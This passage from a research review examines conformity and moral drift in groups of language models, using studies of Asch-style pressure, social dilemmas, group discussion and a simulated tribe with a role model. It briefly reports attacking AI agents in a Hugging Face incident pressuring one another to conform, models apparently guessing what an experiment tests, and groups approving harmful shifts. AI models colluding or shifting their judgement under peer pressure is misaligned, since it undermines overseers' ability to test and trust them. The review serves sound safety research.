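The percentages measure how often a model gave up its own answer for the majority's. When models answered directly, they conformed less to humans and more to their own model family than in the unlabelled condition, but neither difference was statistically significant. A meaningless colour label reduced conformity the most. Without labels, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, while the other 11 averaged about 10.8%.

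Random changes are less of a problem in this experiment. They could account for some of the 13.3%, but all conditions share them, so they can't easily explain the differences between labels.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity when there were no labels and made the average effects of group membership too small to be statistically significant. Keshmirian and colleagues' copies also wrote an argument before every rating, but the ratings of the two models built to reason still rose. Reasoning may protect a correct answer to a factual question better than it protects a moral judgement, because a model can check a calculation but can usually find an argument for either side of a dilemma.

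In Asch's experiment, one ally who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity. When Soffer and colleagues added such an ally against a majority from the model's own group, conformity stayed at 16.4% if the ally belonged to that group too, and rose to 21.4% if the ally came from the other group. The models seem to have treated the outsider's dissent as a reason to side with their own group. The increase disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

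### A partner who acts instead of arguing

A model can also learn what others do without hearing any opinions. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated social dilemmas with a partner. In one, two companies choose each month whether to train their products on data that violates users' privacy. If there are 100 new users to divide, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. The other stories were about honest reporting between business partners and environmentally safe production. Each game also had a neutral version without the moral story.

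The partner was a fixed program that either always cooperated or always defected. After each round, the model was told what the partner had done. The two never communicated, so the partner could influence the model only through its choices.

Backmann and colleagues report how often each model's choice matched the partner's previous one. A model that ignored its partner would match half the time on average, because whatever it did would agree with one kind of partner and disagree with the other. We can therefore estimate how much more a model cooperated with the cooperative partner by doubling its matching rate and subtracting 100:

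| Model | Cooperation, neutral game | Cooperation, moral story | Matched the partner, moral story | Estimated effect of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 53% | 5 points |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% | 16 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% | 52 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 56% | 12 points |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 56% | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 63% | 25 points |
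| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 57% | 13 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% | 21 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 56% | 11 points |

By this estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated about 82% of the time with a partner who always cooperated and 30% with one who always defected. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate hardly changed with its partner's behaviour, but it more than doubled when the game had a moral story. For five of the nine models, the story affected the cooperation rate more than the partner's behaviour did.

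As with the car owners in the tunnel, a model may match its partner for reasons other than conformity. If it stops cooperating after its partner defects, it may be protecting its profits or retaliating. The researchers could separate these explanations from imitation by showing the model what players in other games had done, since those players can neither harm it nor benefit from its choice.

### Evidence about groups of models at work

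These experiments are most useful as evidence about language models themselves. If a hospital lets several models discuss which patient to treat first, a safety test of one model alone could miss a change that appears only in discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues give good reason to test the whole group, though nobody yet knows why the ratings rise.

Agents also influence one another outside such experiments. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the attacking agents called themselves "the swarm" and strongly pressured one another to conform.

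The size of the effect in any particular system is much harder to predict. Small details of the prompt, such as one sentence about a ballot or the word "reconsider", changed the models' answers. Keshmirian and colleagues told every group to aim for consensus, which an actual system might not do. The model copies in their groups rated other people's decisions and never had to carry one out. Their six models date from 2024 and 2025, and the nine in Backmann and colleagues' games are no newer. The more recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more stable than GPT-4o on exam questions, but we can't infer from that whether it would resist a discussion about sacrificing someone. Keshmirian and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can run the same dilemmas on current models.

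A designer who finds a harmful shift can't rely on the group to correct it. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested groups of models on exam-style questions, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Groups that began mostly wrong usually settled on a confident wrong answer. Increasing the group from six agents to 24 didn't help, and groups of different models did worse than their best member. Hu also notes that deciding whether to block a change requires knowing whether the original answer was right. A model's ability to tell whether its answer is right is limited even on exam questions, and people may not agree that a moral dilemma has a correct answer.

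Hao and colleagues had the same difficulty when they prompted for independent answers from the copies most likely to follow their peers. The prompt prevented good changes as well as bad ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. Soffer and colleagues recommend a more practical precaution, which is to record each model's judgement before the discussion starts. If the group then approves something that every member had rejected alone, a person can read the arguments and decide whether they justify the change.

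### A stand-in for human groups

The same discussions cost far less than experiments with people, but they may not be a reliable replacement. Human and model groups both become more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit, but they may do so for different reasons, and the models' reactions to other members don't closely resemble people's. In a study that Soffer and colleagues cite, people conformed 32% of the time to a majority without a group identity, 58% to their own group and 8% to another group. The models' conformity varied much less, from 7.6% to 16.7%, and an ally from the other group shifted it in the wrong direction.

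Copies of one model are also far more alike than the members of a human group. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, five copies disagreed about at least one answer on this share of the 4,900 questions:

| Model | Questions with any disagreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% |

A group of near-identical copies of a language model lacks the stubborn individuals who can decide an outcome, as in the simulated circle of car owners. Giving the copies different personalities might add some variety, but researchers would have to check those personalities against real people.

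The models' training data probably also included the classic dilemmas, which appear in many articles alongside philosophers' arguments and the answers people usually give. The human finding has been public since at least 2022, when *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* appeared. A model that reproduces this finding may be imitating descriptions of groups in its training data. That isn't the whole explanation, since the six models shifted by such different amounts, but it makes agreement with the human result less impressive. Unpublished dilemmas would be a fairer test, especially if human groups discussed the same ones for the same number of rounds.

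Until someone does that, a modeller who replaced the simulated town's car owners with language models would learn mostly about the models. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemma 3 would nearly triple the estimated effect of discussion without any change in the people being modelled.

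## Role models in a simulated tribe

The groups of language models in the previous section discussed one dilemma for a few rounds, and their opinions were recorded only in the conversation. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, placed simulated people in a valley with little food for 30 days and gave them a leader to watch and a written record of their beliefs. They conclude that conformity based on group identity can substantially change what followers value. Their control experiments fit a simpler explanation better, at least for the selfish followers, who hardly changed when the leader's methods failed.

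### A day in the valley

The tribe consists of seven followers and a cooperative role model, Elder Yuri. GPT-4o plays every part. Each follower's instructions describe her moral type. Universal followers care about everybody, reciprocal ones about people who would help them in return, kin-focused ones about their family, and selfish ones only about themselves. Liao and colleagues call the first three types prosocial.

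Each day has four main steps:

1. In the planning step, a follower considers her health, food and allies and writes a short plan.
2. She then takes one action, such as gathering food, sharing it, forming an alliance, robbing someone or exploiting resources, which harms the valley.
3. She reads the "Tribe Daily", a digest of what everyone did, and rates the elder from 1 to 10.
4. Finally, she reflects on why the day's actions turned out as they did, and revises her beliefs.

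Her beliefs are of two kinds. An *expectancy*, from 0 to 1, is how likely she thinks an action is to work. A *value*, from −1 to 1, is how good she thinks it is. The elder, for example, expects exploitation to work more often than cooperation (0.8 compared with 0.7), but gives it a value of −0.9. Only the values count towards the moral score:

score = alliances + sharing − exploitation − robbery.

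It runs from −4 to +4. The elder starts at 3.6 and the followers at −0.7.

Suppose a follower called Ines reads on her first day that the elder shared food and that two exploiters received a warning. She might revise her beliefs like this:

| | Expectancy, morning | Expectancy, evening | Value, morning | Value, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sharing | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
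| Exploitation | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Robbery | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Her score rises from 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.70 − 0.70 = −0.70 in the morning to 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.10 by the evening. (The morning figures are published, and the evening figures are invented.) The prosocial followers' average did pass zero on the first day.

GPT-4o updates Ines's beliefs by writing down new numbers, and no equation determines how far they move. Caticha and Vicente's learning rule, by contrast, fixes the size of every change. We can see from the record which belief changed on which day, but the only explanation we have for why is the one GPT-4o gave.

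### Four experiments

In the first experiment, the elder stayed cooperative. The prosocial followers' average score rose from 0.26 in the first five days to 0.90 in the last five, and the selfish followers' average rose from −0.16 to 0.88. Exploitation and robbery fell by about 65%.

The two groups ended with almost the same score but behaved differently. Selfish followers hardly ever shared food, and they exploited resources much more than prosocial ones did. They may have learned to write that sharing is good without learning to share. Liao and colleagues also found that the selfish followers' explanations shifted from words like "gain" to "alliance" and "long-term", but a self-interested strategist could use those words too.

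Followers also moved only about 37% of the way to the elder's values. Under the averaging rule, a town with one person who never changes his mind eventually agrees with him, so everyone would have reached 3.6. A simple formula in which each follower stays partly attached to her starting beliefs would reproduce the smaller shift. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that language-model agents used to explain behaviour should explain measurably more than such simple rules, and nobody has made that comparison for the valley.

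In the second experiment, the researchers rewrote the elder's beliefs on day 15, taking his score from 3.6 to −3.25. The whole tribe learned that he now considered cooperation foolish. Both groups' scores dropped sharply. The prosocial followers then recovered, while the selfish ones fell below zero. (The main text describes a continuing decline for the selfish followers, but an appendix describes a slow recovery towards zero.)

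Liao and colleagues attribute the prosocial recovery to "moral inertia". But a universal follower is instructed never to rob or fight, so part of the recovery may just be obedience. The selfish followers illustrate a worry, reviewed by Stenseke (2022) in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, that an agent that learns by imitation will be only as virtuous as its exemplar.

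The third experiment added a rival, Warlord Korg, who started at −2.8. Both groups ended up less prosocial than they had been with the elder alone. Liao and colleagues report in their main results that the whole tribe became less cooperative and did not split into opposing camps, but they write in an appendix that it polarised into stable factions. Korg's example may not be the only cause of the decline, since a warlord who robs people also gives them a practical reason to be less generous. If followers only read about him in news from another valley, any effect would have to come from his example.

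The fourth experiment had no established leader. The followers heard a prophecy that one of them, picked at random, would lead the tribe to prosperity. The chosen follower received a note saying that people seemed to look up to her and that she felt "a strange responsibility". One reciprocal follower's average rating rose from about 7 on the first day to over 9.5 at the end, and one selfish follower's moral score rose from −0.6 to 3.2.

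Liao and colleagues say that the prophecy came with no explicit instructions about how to behave, but telling someone that she feels responsible comes close to instructing her. The prophecy also worked reliably only for universal and reciprocal followers, whose instructions already told them to be helpful. Selfish followers developed less consistent reputations. To isolate the prophecy's effect, researchers would need daily ratings of the same followers in a tribe that never heard it.

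### Success or belonging?

Followers might copy a leader because his methods work, or because they identify with him and want to belong to his group. Liao and colleagues tried to separate these motives by repeating the first experiment with one feature changed at a time. The table gives average scores in the first and last five days:

| Version | Prosocial, first | Prosocial, last | Selfish, first | Selfish, last |
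|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| The elder's cooperation always fails | −0.62 | 0.73 | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| He succeeds through gifts nobody else has | −0.59 | 0.63 | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| Followers don't reflect on him | −0.62 | 0.68 | −0.61 | −0.06 |

The second row is the most informative. The elder was still the tribe's role model, but selfish followers hardly changed once his cooperation stopped working. We would expect this if they had been copying success. If they had mainly wanted to belong, a failing elder should still have influenced them somewhat.

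The prosocial followers are better evidence for Liao and colleagues' conclusion. They reached 0.73 even when the elder kept failing, whereas prosocial followers in tribes with no role model reportedly gained only a little. Something other than the elder's success apparently influenced them. They may have felt a sense of belonging, or he may have reminded them of values already in their instructions.

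None of the versions varies whether followers see the elder as one of their own. An experimenter could test this by making him equally successful but a member of a rival tribe. If selfish followers copied him just as readily, shared identity would explain little of their change.

In the last row, removing part of the reflection step also interferes with the measurement, because followers revise their values during that step. Their scores would probably rise less even if the elder had influenced their behaviour just as much.

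The scores for the first five days also look suspicious. In all three altered versions, both groups averaged about −0.6 or −0.7, close to their starting score, while in the original they had already moved far from it. This is especially odd in the third row, where the elder was just as successful as before. Either the changes had a very large effect from the first day, or the original run differed in some other way. Liao and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could restart all four versions from identical beliefs and report the scores before the first day.

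### A rich elder and a helpful newspaper

The elder starts with 396 health points and each follower with 24. He can be generous at little risk, and an alliance with him is probably worth more than one with a hungry neighbour. One selfish follower explained on the first day that the elder's alliances showed "a strong strategic mind" and suited her goal of acquiring resources. Starting the elder with 24 health points, like his followers, would test the influence of his example more fairly.

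The followers also began with instructions to regard the elder as an important reference point. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, argues that researchers studying how a first number biases later guesses may show the model a number but shouldn't tell it to pay attention to that number. By this standard, Liao and colleagues may put an elder in the valley but shouldn't tell followers that he matters. Simulating four kinds of tribe, with a rich or a poor elder and with or without the instruction, would separate the effect of his wealth from that of the instruction.

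Other parts of the simulation also discourage exploitation. Before every action, the prompt includes a reminder to followers that exploitation and robbery are "morally questionable", and the Tribe Daily reports exploitation as a warning. A neutral digest would only list who did what.

Liao and colleagues tested two rewordings, but under the conditions of the prophecy experiment. They call the differences negligible, although the prosocial followers' gain was 0.33 with one wording and 0.57 with the other. In half of the audited simulations, the prompts contained constraints that predetermined the outcome. When the auditors repeated five well-known experiments with stricter controls, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

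GPT-4o may also have guessed the experiment's purpose. In the audit's pilot review of 39 papers, models of its generation identified an experiment's purpose from the instructions about half the time. Researchers could give GPT-4o the valley's instructions and ask it what the experiment is testing. They could also rely less on the model's written beliefs about itself and instead measure how much food a follower gives away when the gift won't appear in the digest.

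The published margins appear to be standard deviations across runs. If they are, selfish followers' final scores differ too much between the original and each altered version for chance to explain, even with only three runs per condition. The corresponding differences for prosocial followers could all be due to chance. More runs would help most with the finer claims, such as who recovers after the elder's collapse.

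The result also depends on the model. With MiniMax-M2.5 and Gemini-2.5-flash, selfish followers' scores rose too, but took 13 and 11 days to pass zero instead of four, and ended at only 0.36 and 0.24. Showing that these models also copy success would require repeating the altered versions with them.

Increasing the number of followers made almost no difference. Selfish followers gained 1.04 points in groups of seven, 1.07 in groups of 12 and 1.09 in groups of 17. This suggests that each follower was mainly reacting to the elder and the digest, and that the followers had little influence on one another. Running the simulation with the elder and a single follower would test this. If her score rose just as much, the simulation would mostly show the elder's influence on each follower.

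### Asking people the same questions

Liao and colleagues also surveyed people about imaginary situations in the valley. In four questions that mentioned the elder's group, 62.1% of answers were cooperative and 10.0% were exploitative, compared with 35.7% and 26.8% in four questions without a role model.

The two sets covered different situations and offered different answers. Eight of the 16 options in the first set were cooperative, compared with six of the 16 in the second. Someone who clicked at random would have cooperated 50% of the time in the first set and 37.5% in the second, and this gap of 12.5 percentage points is nearly half the reported difference.

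The two most similar questions are about a person who has grown rich through exploitation and begins to have doubts. When the story included the elder, 54.5% chose to form an alliance, compared with 39.1% who chose an alliance or sharing without him. The share choosing exploitation was only about five percentage points lower with the elder. The published percentages also match whole numbers of people out of 110, and several are impossible with the 215 valid responses reported. A better survey would give two random groups otherwise identical questions and mention the elder to only one group.

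### Changing minds or changing populations

The followers' moral types come from an earlier simulation, which Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*. The researchers used it to study how morality could have evolved among prehistoric hunter-gatherers if selfish individuals had an advantage. The simulated people hunt, gather, share, fight and have children. Each child inherits its parent's moral type, and nobody's type changes during the simulation.

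The 2025 version, run with GPT-4.1-mini, started with two people of each type:

| Conditions | Who did best | Zhou and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap communication, visible moral types | kin-focused | they avoided disputes over sharing and had children early |
| Costly communication | selfish | the others spent too long negotiating |
| Hidden moral types | kin-focused and universal | reciprocal people punished cheats and looked selfish |

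In this simulation, morality spreads because some types leave more descendants. If a share *p* of the population is cooperative, and cooperative and selfish people leave an average of *A* and *B* surviving children, the cooperative share of the next generation is

*pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*).

With *p* at one half, *A* = 3 and *B* = 1, the share of unselfish members rises from 50% to 75%. The elder's tribe could make the same change without any births if half of its selfish members changed their minds. A survey would show the same share in both tribes, but only the elder's tribe is likely to change again soon if its leader turns selfish. In Axelrod's norms game, copying could represent either births or changes of mind.

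When people in a simulation can both learn and die, researchers need to separate the effects of learning and death on the average score. For example, suppose four followers have prosociality scores of −1, −1, 1 and 1, which average zero. One of the selfish followers starves, and the other three each become 0.2 more prosocial. The average rises to 0.53, with 0.33 of the increase due to the death and 0.2 due to learning. Researchers can separate the two effects by tracking each survivor's score from the first day to the last.
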